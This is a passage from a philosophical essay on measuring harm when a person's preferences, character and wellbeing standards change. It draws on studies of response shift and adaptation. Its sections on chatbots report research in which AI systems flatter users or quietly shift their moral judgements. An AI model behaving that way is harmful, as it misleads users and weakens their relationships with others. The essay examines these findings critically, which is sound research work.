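Perhaps Mira's preferences about her own preferences could settle the matter. She might want to go on caring about her friends, or wish that she cared less about what strangers think. Philosophers call these higher-order preferences. On this approach, we would follow whichever preferences, earlier or later, she would prefer to have.

Pettigrew raises two problems for giving priority to higher-order preferences. First, they often change along with a person's other preferences. Before adopting a child, he prefers to be someone who puts his friends first, and afterwards he would prefer to be someone who puts his child first. We would then have to choose between his earlier and later higher-order preferences. Second, it isn't clear why higher-order preferences should have priority. If Mira wants to watch videos but wishes she didn't, she could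 resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

Zinke shows how someone could exploit the first problem. Suppose the teenager wants to be a pop star and wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. Changing only the ambition would violate the second preference. But if we first make her stop minding interference and then change the ambition, we never act against a preference she still has. The same method works for any number of levels of preference, as long as the manipulator starts at the highest level and works down.

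We can block this by asking Mira before the year starts which kinds of change she would welcome, since the feed can't later alter what she said then. She might be happy for her tastes to change because of a friend's arguments or because she has tried something new, but not because someone tuned a ranking system to keep her watching. This allows more growth than simply using her earlier preferences, because she can welcome a change without yet wanting the things it will make her want.

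Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century shows a drawback of holding people to such statements. He will inherit land and wants to give it to the poor. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he makes his wife promise not to let him keep the land, whatever he says later. By the time he inherits, his ideals have faded, and he asks her to release him from the arrangement. Many people think she should keep the promise. Asker suspects this is because giving land to the poor is good. If he had first made her promise to stop him giving the land away, and then become more generous, few people would think she should keep that promise.

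This is a good reason not to treat an earlier statement as binding on the person who made it, but the statement can still constrain others. If Mira said she didn't want a ranking system to change her tastes, and the company's system changed them anyway, she may decide to keep her new tastes, but the company can't cite them as evidence that she wanted the change. Such statements will usually be incomplete, because few people have views about more than a handful of the ways they might change.

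### Preferences shaped by deprivation

The discussion so far has assumed that a person has earlier preferences to go back to. But some people have adjusted to bad circumstances since childhood and may never have wanted anything better. Philosophers and economists call such preferences adaptive, meaning that people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we measure harm by what the fox now wants, keeping the grapes from him doesn't harm him. Elster thinks this preference is suspect because frustration caused it, without the fox choosing or noticing the change. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which someone trains herself to want what she can have, as a Stoic might.

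The fable conflates a change in belief with a change in taste. The fox comes to believe that the grapes are sour, and if he is wrong, we can criticise his preference as misinformed without asking where it came from. We could not make that criticism if he knew the grapes were sweet but no longer liked sweet things.

Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want no more than seems possible. If we measured how well off they were by whether they got what they wanted, we would greatly underestimate their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for decades while men did better-paid work that was closed to women. Jayamma didn't protest, because she regarded this as how things were. Nussbaum therefore relies less on preferences. She lists central capabilities, such as being able to live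 in good health and to take part in politics, and argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each.

If we instead go by what someone like Jayamma would have wanted had she grown up with better options, others can use the same reasoning to dismiss people who really are content. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they wouldn't choose to be non-disabled. Others sometimes reply that these people have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reply assumes that being disabled is bad for a person, which is what it is supposed to show. Most of us come to like features of ourselves that we couldn't have changed, and nobody treats this as a reason to doubt us unless they already think the feature is a misfortune.

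Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that adaptation itself isn't what makes adaptive preferences suspect. Two invented cases support this claim. In the first, a runner who loses the use of her legs takes up chess and comes to love it more than she ever loved running. Her preference adapted to her circumstances, but there seems to be nothing wrong with it. In the second, a woman who has always had good options reads a persuasive book and becomes convinced that women deserve half of men's pay. Her preference for low pay isn't adaptive, yet it is no better a guide to her interests than if she had grown up with no alternative.

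### History or content

If Dorsey is right, we might look only at the content of a preference and disqualify it if what the person wants is bad for her. This would handle the woman who wants half pay. But someone then has to decide what is good for people independently of what they want, which brings us close to an objective list theory. Barnes's objection is also a warning about who writes the list. (Whether it should exclude wants that are bad for *other* people is a separate question about a person's character.)

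The content of the new desires also can't explain everything that seems wrong with Arneson's pill. The pill could instead give the man who swallows it admirable desires, such as a passion for reading about science. Then neither his old life nor his new one would contain anything objectionable. If it still seems wrong to slip the pill into his drink, this must be partly because of how he would acquire his new desires and what he would lose. However, a rule that disqualified every preference with a cause the person didn't choose would disqualify almost all of them, since nobody chooses their first language or childhood home.

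A preference's history seems to be a reason to examine it more closely, but not enough to disqualify it. We can ask whether the preference rests on a false belief, as the fox's may, whether it survives when the missing option becomes available, and whether the person still endorses it after learning how she came to have it. The runner's love of chess would probably pass all three tests, and Jayamma's acceptance of her pay might fail the second. But Pettigrew's preference for being a parent would also pass all three, even in the version where the government manipulated him. So passing the tests can support the claim that a new preference now reflects what is good for someone, but it doesn't show that anyone was entitled to produce that preference.

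Mira may have adapted too. Her closest friend moved away and the feed was always available, so she might have stopped wanting close friendships because they had become hard to get. A researcher could investigate this by making company easy to find again, for example through a weekly group near her home, and measuring her preferences after a few months. If she started wanting close friends again, her later score of 6 for life with the feed would partly reflect a lack of alternatives. If she went to the group and still preferred her evenings with the feed, adaptation would be a less likely explanation and the 6 should count for more. She would still have lost 2 points by her earlier preferences.

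## When a person becomes morally worse

Suppose by the end of her year with the feed, Mira has also become less kind. She used to ring friends who were having a hard time. Now she rarely bothers, and she enjoys mocking strangers in the comments. She approves of the change and thinks she used to be a pushover, so the change is not a loss when measured by her satisfaction rating or her later preferences. The feed has probably harmed the people she now treats worse, but it is less clear whether it also harmed her by making her a worse person.

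### Plato's argument

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus claims that a just man helps his friends and harms his enemies. In the online Perseids translation, Socrates gets him to agree that horses who are harmed become worse in the excellence of horses, not of dogs, and that people who are harmed become worse in the excellence distinctive of human beings. Socrates takes that excellence to be justice, so he infers that harming people makes them less just. He concludes that a just man wouldn't harm anyone, because justice can't produce injustice any more than heat can make things cold.

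This is hard to believe as an account of all harm, since a broken nose doesn't make Bob any less just. Mira's case depends only on the reverse claim, that making someone less just harms them. But the horse example supports that claim less well than it seems to. A lame horse is both a worse horse and worse off, but a racehorse that loses all interest in running may have a much more pleasant life, even though it is a worse racehorse. Plato could reply that winning races is something people want from horses, not part of a horse's own excellence. He would then have to show that justice is good for the just person, rather than only something other people want from him.

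If vice does harm the vicious person, it can greatly change how much harm we count. Pruss (2024) imagines that Alice physically abuses Bob, which causes him to become an abuser. Both are now abusers, but Bob has also suffered physically, so Alice seems to have harmed him more than herself, contrary to the Socratic view that wrongdoers harm themselves most. Someone could object that the moral harm to Bob is smaller because he is less responsible for becoming an abuser, but Alice may also be less responsible if someone once abused her.

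### Whether virtue is good for the person who has it

This is a disagreement about which goods count when we measure harm. On objective theories that count virtue as a good, becoming less kind is itself a loss for Mira, even if she never notices it. If parents could choose between two equally happy futures for their newborn son, one in which he is kind and one in which he is callous but never feels guilty or gets caught, most would choose the first and would think they were choosing it for his sake.

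How much the loss matters depends on the theory of wellbeing. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots should serve people's long-term wellbeing, and cites the Aristotelian idea that wellbeing consists in flourishing through virtuous action. On that view, a life without virtue can't go well. If virtue is only one of several goods that make up wellbeing, the feed could harm Mira by making her less kind and still benefit her overall by giving her enough of the other goods.

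One reply is that the parents also care about the people their son will meet, and want a son they can admire. An admirable life isn't always good for the person who lives it. When a soldier dies to save his friends, we call it a sacrifice because we think he lost something. A defender of the objective theory can say that the soldier gained in virtue but lost far more by dying, so the reply doesn't refute the theory. But it does show that our admiration for virtuous people isn't enough to support the theory.

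For a hedonist, moral worsening is bad for Mira only if it eventually makes her life less pleasant. It usually is bad for people, and the hedonist can explain this by pointing out that callous people tend to lose their friends. Anderson and colleagues also cite research that links higher wellbeing with attention to other people, and more depression and anxiety with attention to oneself. These links don't show which causes which, but they fit the hedonist's explanation.

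The difficult case for hedonism is someone who becomes morally worse without suffering for it. Suppose a stranger drugs a rich and charming man, and the drug makes him callous for the rest of his life without making his life any less pleasant. The hedonist has to say that he lost nothing. She can add that our discomfort is concern for his wife and children, but many people would feel sorry for him too.

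Preference theories can sometimes count the change as a loss even without such consequences. If Mira used to want to be kind for its own sake, becoming callous frustrates that earlier preference, though not her later ones.

On a third view, corrupting Mira may wrong her or endanger others without lowering her wellbeing. Haslanger (2006) suggests that "moral harm" to someone might mean the violation of a moral obligation to that person. A company that changed Mira's character without her knowledge could morally harm her in this sense even if her life went no worse. The change may mostly harm other people. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes third-party harms, in which a chatbot changes how its user treats friends and family who have never used it.

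This view lets us condemn corruption without insisting that cruel people are always badly off. However, secretly making Mira kinder would also violate her autonomy, so the violation can't explain why making her crueller seems worse. The danger to others explains most of the difference, but it doesn't apply if someone makes a dying man spiteful in his last hour, when he can no longer hurt anyone. People who think this harms him have a reason to accept the objective view.

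A researcher can measure the change without settling this dispute. She can report changes in a person's conduct separately from changes in their wellbeing, and readers can decide whether worse conduct is itself a loss of wellbeing. If she combines the two into a single score, she is assuming that it is.

### When standards fall along with conduct

Mira's own opinion of her character is a poor measure of whether it has got worse. Ifländer and colleagues argue that emotions direct attention, so a system that gradually reshapes a person's emotions also changes what she notices. As a result, she "cannot easily register what she has stopped caring about". Their argument is theoretical, and they don't test it experimentally.

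The same thing can happen through a change of standards alone. Suppose Mira used to help her friends eight out of every ten times they asked, and now helps five times out of ten. Before the year, she thought a decent person would help at least seven times, and now she thinks four is enough. She exceeded her own standard by one then and still does, so if we asked her how she measured up to it, she could honestly report no decline.

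| Standard | Minimum help out of ten | Mira's present conduct compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Her present standard | 4 | +1 |
| Her earlier standard | 7 | −2 |
| The standard she would have had without the feed | 8 | −3 |
| An independent standard | 6 | −1 |

Mira's earlier standard is the easiest to obtain, since a researcher can ask her about it before the feed influences her. But using it assumes that she was right before, or at least that her old views should have authority over her new ones.

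The standard she would have had without the feed allows for changes that would have happened anyway. In this invented example, losing a close friend would have made her think that people should help each other more. A researcher would have to estimate that standard, probably from similar people without the feed. The standard might also be morally bad. If a man grows up in a racist town and a book changes his mind, the standard he would have had without the book is racist.

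An independent standard can show that a person was wrong both before and after a change, or that a whole comparison group is wrong. But this assumes that someone can justify the standard, and researchers may simply use their own moral opinions. They can reduce that risk by choosing conduct that few people defend, such as breaking promises for convenience, and by asking the people affected by it.

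Helping more is better by every standard in the table, so Mira's conduct got worse by all of them. Cases are harder when the old and new standards differ on what counts as better.

### Why moral learning can look like decline

Imagine a manager who has always found jobs for his relatives and considers it a duty. He gradually comes to think that this is unfair to other applicants, and turns down his cousin. By his earlier standards, he has become disloyal. Suppose his rating of how wrong it is to refuse a relative has fallen from 8 out of 10 to 2. Someone whose rating for humiliating a colleague has fallen from 8 to 2 has changed their view by the same 6 points. We can't tell from the size of the change which of them has learned something and which has become worse.

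Athenians accused Socrates of corrupting the young, partly because his questions showed people how little they knew about virtue. Mintoff (2015), in *Gaita on Philosophy, Corruption, and Justification*, discusses a modern version of the charge. Raimond Gaita thinks that some things are evil even to consider, and that academic philosophy teaches students to consider them. On his view, a student who seriously asks whether evil is an illusion is already corrupt, while a defender of philosophy could see the same question as part of learning to think about morality. Gaita and the defender can agree about how far the student has moved from her old beliefs and still disagree about whether she has become worse.

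An experiment on chatbots has the same limitation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with one that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5.

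Among the 26 participants with usable ratings in both directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings after the neutral conversations barely changed. People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one next time even without a chatbot, which could explain this pattern, but Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this out.

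Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. The experiment uses people's earlier ratings as a historical baseline and the neutral conversations as a comparison, so it can show that the persuasive chatbot changed people's judgements. To say whether the change was for better or worse, we would need an independent view of how wrong each act was.

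### Chatbots that side with the user

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects people in conflicts with others. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two studies, people imagined themselves as the person seeking advice in one of four conflicts adapted from an online forum, whose users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with them or criticised them. The researchers also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) and its stated source (human or AI). In the third study, people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

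Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score combined willingness to apologise, to make things better, and to change something about themselves. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of the flattering replies relative to the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
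|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the style nor the stated source significantly changed these effects. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of people who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

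Participants still rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". An account from Stanford (2026), where Cheng works, suggests this is partly because chatbots rarely tell users outright that they are right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The chatbot called this unconventional, but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A company that relied on user ratings could easily mistake this kind of reply for good advice.

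### What the control condition supplies

The experiments in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a critical response as the control. The researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the control version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show how people responded to flattery compared with criticism, not how they would have felt without a chatbot.

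Suppose people's conviction of being right averages 5 after flattery and 4 after criticism. If it would have been 4 without a conversation, the flattery raised it by a point. If it would have been 5, the flattery had no effect and the criticism lowered it by a point. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

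A later team that included Cheng and Lee did use a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. In their three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so the results don't contradict the earlier experiments, but they do make it more plausible that criticism produced part of the original difference.

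The critical replies are a more plausible normative baseline in the imagined conflicts than in the live chats. In the imagined conflicts, they matched the forum's judgement and so might be what an honest adviser owed the user. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the live chats, so some participants may have been right, and a person who apologises to someone who mistreated her hasn't necessarily become better.

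Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng objects that online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. The researchers reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose the judgements of people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect AI to be neutral. A close friend might be more indulgent than a stranger, or more willing to tell the user she is wrong.

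None of these experiments shows that anyone's character got worse. Character is a lasting tendency to act in certain ways across many situations, and Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes to one conflict immediately after one exchange. Someone who refuses to apologise that afternoon may change her mind by the weekend. Cheng worries that sycophantic advice will make people worse at handling uncomfortable situations, but her experiments were too short to test this. Researchers could assign people to different chatbots for several months, then study how they behave in new conflicts they never discussed with the chatbot. They would also need to ask the other people in those conflicts, because a participant whose standards had fallen might sincerely report that she had behaved well.

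## When the wellbeing scale changes with the person

Changing standards can distort people's ratings of their wellbeing as well as their ratings of their own conduct. Mira rated her life 7 out of 10 before her year with the feed and 6 after it, and we have taken both answers at face value. But if she now expects more from life, her rating could have dropped from 7 to 6 without her life getting any worse.

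### Feeling better or answering differently

Suppose a man loses the use of his legs, rates his life at 3 a month later, and rates it at 7 after two years. He may feel much better than he did. Psychologists call it hedonic adaptation when a person's feelings return towards their former level after something good or bad happens. Or he may feel the same as he did in the first month but now compare himself with other patients instead of his old self. In that case, the meaning of his rating has changed, which researchers call response shift.

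Adaptation can cause response shift, and the two can happen at once, but adaptation can also happen without response shift. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2023) defines response shift as the part of a change in people's answers that arises because the question now means something different to them, and not because the thing being measured has changed. As an example of adaptation without response shift, the paper describes a patient who seeks out pain medication. She adapts to her illness and has less pain, but the numbers on the pain scale mean the same to her as before.

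Hedonic adaptation covers several processes. In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the phrase "hedonic treadmill" and compared adaptation to the way our senses get used to light or noise. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) calls this comparison too narrow and lists eight forms of adaptation, including becoming insensitive to something unpleasant, putting it in perspective, being protected from it by other people, and acquiring new preferences.

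People can become content again with or without getting back what they lost. One care-home resident said that a mobility scooter had saved his life because he could visit his old friends in town again. Another resident might become equally content by ceasing to care about his friends. Klausen and colleagues also discuss "mere relabeling", in which people only learn to describe themselves as doing well. They suspect that pure cases are rare, because people who habitually describe their lives positively probably become less aware of their problems.

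### Standards, priorities and concepts

In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation caused by a change in her internal standards, her priorities or her concept of what she is rating. Vanier, Oort and colleagues give an example of a patient for each of these three causes in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (2021).

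A change in standards is called recalibration. A patient rates his chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then he has renal colic, which is far more painful than anything he had imagined. He now rates the same back pain at 3.

Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life counts towards someone's overall rating. If a car crash permanently limits a patient's movement, she might give more weight to her relationships and less to her physical abilities. Her overall rating could then rise even if nothing else improved.

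In reconceptualisation, the patient changes her idea of what the question is about. Someone who used to think of exhaustion as a physical problem might, after going through depression, start to count it as part of her mental health. Her answers about mental health would then cover more than they used to.

Patients describe such changes in interviews. In *Response shifting*, Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies that used qualitative methods. In one study of stem cell transplant patients, 15 (54%) indicated they had changed their idea of a good quality of life, and some called theirs good for their age. Sixteen said different things now mattered to them. Work, money and a tidy home had become less important, and family and friends more important. But most struggled to say whether their definition of quality of life had changed, and the researchers found it hard to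 tell a new concept of quality of life from new priorities.

In another of the studies, men treated for prostate cancer readily reported sexual and urinary problems when an interviewer asked about them. But they tended to leave these problems out when they rated their general health, because they didn't think of them as health problems. Anyone who looked only at their general ratings would have missed much of what the treatment had done to them.

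### Asking people to rate their earlier state again

The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues coined the term "response shift" in 1979, after a training programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suspected that participants now judged themselves by a different standard. They proposed the then-test, which asks people, straight after the second rating, to rate how they had been before the programme. The test relies on people using the same standard for both ratings when they give them in one sitting.

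Suppose Mira takes a then-test at the end of the year and rates her earlier life at 5.5 instead of 7. We can split the observed change in her ratings into two parts:

after − before = (after − then-test) + (then-test − before)

6 − 7 = (6 − 5.5) + (5.5 − 7)

−1 = 0.5 − 1.5.

The adjusted change is a gain of 0.5, and the response shift is −1.5. Some researchers subtract the then-test from the earlier rating instead, which would make the shift +1.5. A researcher who trusted the then-test would conclude that Mira's life had improved slightly and that her standards had risen.

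Adjustments like this often affect results. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies that had looked for response shift. In 61 of the 89 studies that gave enough information to compare results with and without an adjustment, adjusting changed the size or statistical significance of at least one result, or a decision based on it. Adjusting made a difference to 207 of 502 individual results. In a study of adolescents, a small adjustment turned an apparent decline in mood into an improvement, as in Mira's case. In another study, patients' ratings of their fatigue shifted after cognitive behavioural therapy, but the therapy looked just as effective after the adjustment.

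However, most of the 89 studies used the then-test, which assumes that people remember their earlier state correctly (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021, *Critical examination of current response shift methods*). An adjustment can therefore change a result without making it more accurate. If Mira's standards haven't changed and she has forgotten how good her life was, the 5.5 is wrong and she did lose a point.

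Mira might make this mistake because of what she believes about the feed. When people can't remember how they were, they often start from how they are now and work backwards using a theory about what has changed. If she believes the feed has been good for her, she may infer that her life was worse before it. People who have put a lot of effort into a treatment may also want to believe it worked.

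Sprangers and colleagues point out that asking Mira what number she gave a year ago isn't a clean test of her memory, because someone who has adopted a new standard may be unable to recall an answer she gave by the old one. In *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, researchers tried adjusting older hospital patients' then-test answers for recall errors, and concluded that such errors probably affect these answers in similar patients.

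### When the shift is a change in values

Mira could also answer 5.5 because her priorities have changed, even if her memory is perfect and her standards are the same. Suppose her overall rating is a weighted average of how her friendships and her entertainment are going. She weighted the two equally before the year, but now gives friendship 0.25 and entertainment 0.75.

| | Friendship | Entertainment | Overall, by earlier priorities | Overall, by later priorities |
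|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year | 10 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| After the year | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

These invented figures produce all three of Mira's answers. Before the year, she rated her life 7 by her earlier priorities. Now, by her later priorities, she rates her present life 6 and her earlier life 5.5. The year was a loss of 1 point by her earlier priorities and a gain of 0.5 by her later ones. So the "adjusted" change is just the change measured by her later priorities, and the then-test gives us no reason to prefer it to the change measured by her earlier ones.

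Calling this shift a measurement error assumes that her wellbeing doesn't depend on her priorities, but on a desire theory it does. A researcher could avoid some of the confusion by asking about friendship and entertainment separately, and how much each matters to her. Then readers could see that her friendships had got worse by 4 points, which neither overall comparison shows.

### Checking the scale in other ways

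Researchers can ask people to rate a vignette, a short description of an imaginary person's life, instead of asking them to remember their own past. The description stays the same, so a different rating at the end of the year suggests that people have changed how they judge lives. Mira might rate a woman who has a secure job but whose closest friend lives far away. If she gives this woman a 6 before the year and a 4.5 after it, that would be some evidence that her standards have risen, but she could also have come to care more about friendship. The method also assumes that people judge themselves the same way they judge the person in the vignette, and Sébille and colleagues warn that ratings may change for irrelevant reasons if the vignette is outside people's experience.

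In momentary sampling, people report how they feel at several points during the day, so they don't have to remember a whole year or decide how much each part of life matters. Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) used this method in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They gave 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to report their moods over a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. This is evidence of real adaptation, although "very pleasant" might still mean something different to someone who is often ill. Momentary sampling also leaves out anything that matters to a person without affecting her mood.

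Behavioural and clinical measures, such as how often Mira sees friends or whether she has symptoms of depression, depend less on how she uses a scale from 0 to 10. If her rating rises while her clinical condition gets worse, she may have adapted, so we can't assume the clinical measure is right and her rating is wrong. Klausen and colleagues note that many older adults suffer from depression, yet older adults tend to report high satisfaction with their lives. They recommend weighing both kinds of evidence.

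Researchers can also test statistically whether a questionnaire measures the same thing at both dates. They assume that several questions reflect a single underlying quantity, such as the severity of a person's pain, and model each answer roughly as

answer = a + b × underlying quantity + error.

Here, a is the question's starting level and b is how strongly its answers follow the underlying quantity. If a changes between the two dates, researchers usually infer that people's standards have changed. If b changes, they infer that people's priorities have changed, and if a question starts or stops reflecting the quantity at all, they infer that people's concept of the quantity has changed.

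These inferences can be wrong. In an example from Sébille and colleagues, patients rate their most acute pain lower than before, although their pain in general has hardly changed. They may have got used to acute pain, or they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. The tests also assume that most of the questions have kept their meaning. If Mira's standards rose for every question at once, all her answers would drop, and the researcher would conclude that her wellbeing had fallen. Many surveys ask only one question about life satisfaction, so researchers can't run this kind of test on them.

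Sprangers and colleagues conclude that no existing quantitative method can prove that a rating's meaning has changed. They recommend also interviewing some participants, for instance by showing them their old and new answers and asking them to explain the difference. Participants may misremember, but interviews can reveal, for example, that a patient first compared himself with his healthy brother and later with the man in the next bed.

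### How far people adapt

The most famous study of adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978). They asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 others to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The averages were 4.00 for the winners, 2.96 for the paralysed people and 3.82 for the comparison group. The paralysed people were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although many people cite the study as evidence that accident victims end up as happy as everyone else. The researchers also had no ratings from before the accidents or lottery wins, so they couldn't measure how far anyone's happiness had returned to its earlier level.

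The researchers asked participants how happy they used to be. The paralysed participants rated their past happiness at 4.41 on average, while the comparison group averaged 3.32. The researchers put this difference down to nostalgia. If they were right, a then-test would have exaggerated how much happiness the accident victims had lost.

Later researchers used panel surveys, which question the same people every year and so include ratings from before the event. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their ratings fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary) and recovered little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people recover about 30 to 50% of the loss,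 depending on how severe the disability is. They used the same British survey as Lucas, so the disagreement probably comes partly from differences in how the researchers defined disability and modelled recovery.

Lucas, Andrew Clark and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs, then moved back towards its earlier level. But on average it didn't recover completely, even among people who found new work.

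The evidence on whether people adapt to changes in income is mixed. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch (2010) studied 7,812 people in Germany and found that the effect of a change in income on happiness faded significantly over four years. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. People may therefore seem to adapt more or less to money depending on whether researchers ask how they feel or how they judge their lives.

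None of these studies can fully rule out response shift. If people lower their standards after a misfortune, their ratings will make them look better off than they are. A lasting drop in ratings would then, if anything, understate the loss. A full recovery in ratings is harder to interpret, because it could reflect better feelings, lower standards or both.

### Whether whole populations rescale their answers

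Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik have studied whether people in general change how they use life-satisfaction scales. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), they combine people's current ratings with their ratings of their own past, much as a then-test does. Americans' average ratings changed little over the second half of the twentieth century, although the country became much richer. After correcting for rescaling, Prati and Senik find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. They also use rescaling to explain why Ukrainians reported being about as satisfied with life during the war as before it.

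However, Prati and Senik's earlier work gives a reason for caution. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), they compared what more than 50,000 Europeans remembered about their past satisfaction with what they had reported at the time. On average, people remembered being less satisfied than they had reported, and so overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people tended to exaggerate their improvement, while unhappy people tended to exaggerate their decline. Prati and Senik treated these gaps as errors of memory.

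The later paper uses the same kind of gap as evidence that the scale has changed. Both processes could be at work, but we can't determine how much each contributes from past and present ratings alone. The correction seems useful for showing that flat ratings don't prove wellbeing has stayed the same. I put less trust in the exact size of the improvement it implies.

### What adaptation does to a loss

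Whether a harm ends when someone's feelings recover completely depends on what she lost. On a hedonist view, the harm is over once her life is as pleasant as it would otherwise have been, but the unpleasant months before she recovered still count. If only her wellbeing ratings have recovered, the harm continues even though her ratings don't show it.

On an objective list theory that includes friendship, losing her friend would still count as a loss for Mira even if her feelings fully recovered. On a preference theory, it may count as a loss by her earlier preferences but not by her later ones.

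Disability shows why we shouldn't assume that one of these losses must remain. Thomas Schramme, whom Klausen and colleagues discuss, argues that a disability may not be absolutely harmful to someone who sees it as part of who she is. She might still be better off without it, which would make it harmful relative to that alternative. But this wouldn't show that her life is going badly, or that she is wrong when she says it is going well.

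Response shift can also distort a comparison with people who never experienced the event. Suppose Mira's then-test answer is accurate, the whole shift of −1.5 is a rise in her standards, and the shift is equal at every point on the scale. Suppose also that the feed caused the rise and that her standards would otherwise have stayed the same. By her old standards, her present life would score 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. Without the feed, she would have rated her life at 5 by those standards, so the feed's benefit would be 2.5 points instead of 1. If the 5.5 is only a mistake of memory, the benefit is still 1 point. A researcher who knew exactly what Mira would have said without the feed would still need to find out which standards Mira used when she answered 6 before choosing between these figures.

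## What social media experiments compare

Researchers can't observe the year Mira would have had without the feed, but they can randomly choose which of many people like her will go without it, then compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things the researchers didn't think to measure, such as how many people have just lost a close friend. Both groups live through the same weeks, so each shows roughly what would have happened to the other if the assignments had been swapped.

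In an experiment that pays people to quit, the people who carry on as usual are the control group, and

average effect of quitting = average wellbeing of those who quit − average wellbeing of the control group.

To measure the feed's effect on its users, we reverse the subtraction and use the people who quit as the counterfactual baseline. Either way, the result is an average, so an effect of zero could mean that quitting changed nothing, or that it helped half the group and hurt the other half equally.

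The control group also shows why we can't just ask people how they feel before and after quitting. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Between the first survey and the last, people in the control groups came to feel about 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse, and by December they had recovered. Deactivating Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the control group. On these averages, a person who took a break from Facebook would have felt 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations worse at the end of it than at the start. With only a before-and-after comparison, we would have blamed the break for a decline that came with the election.

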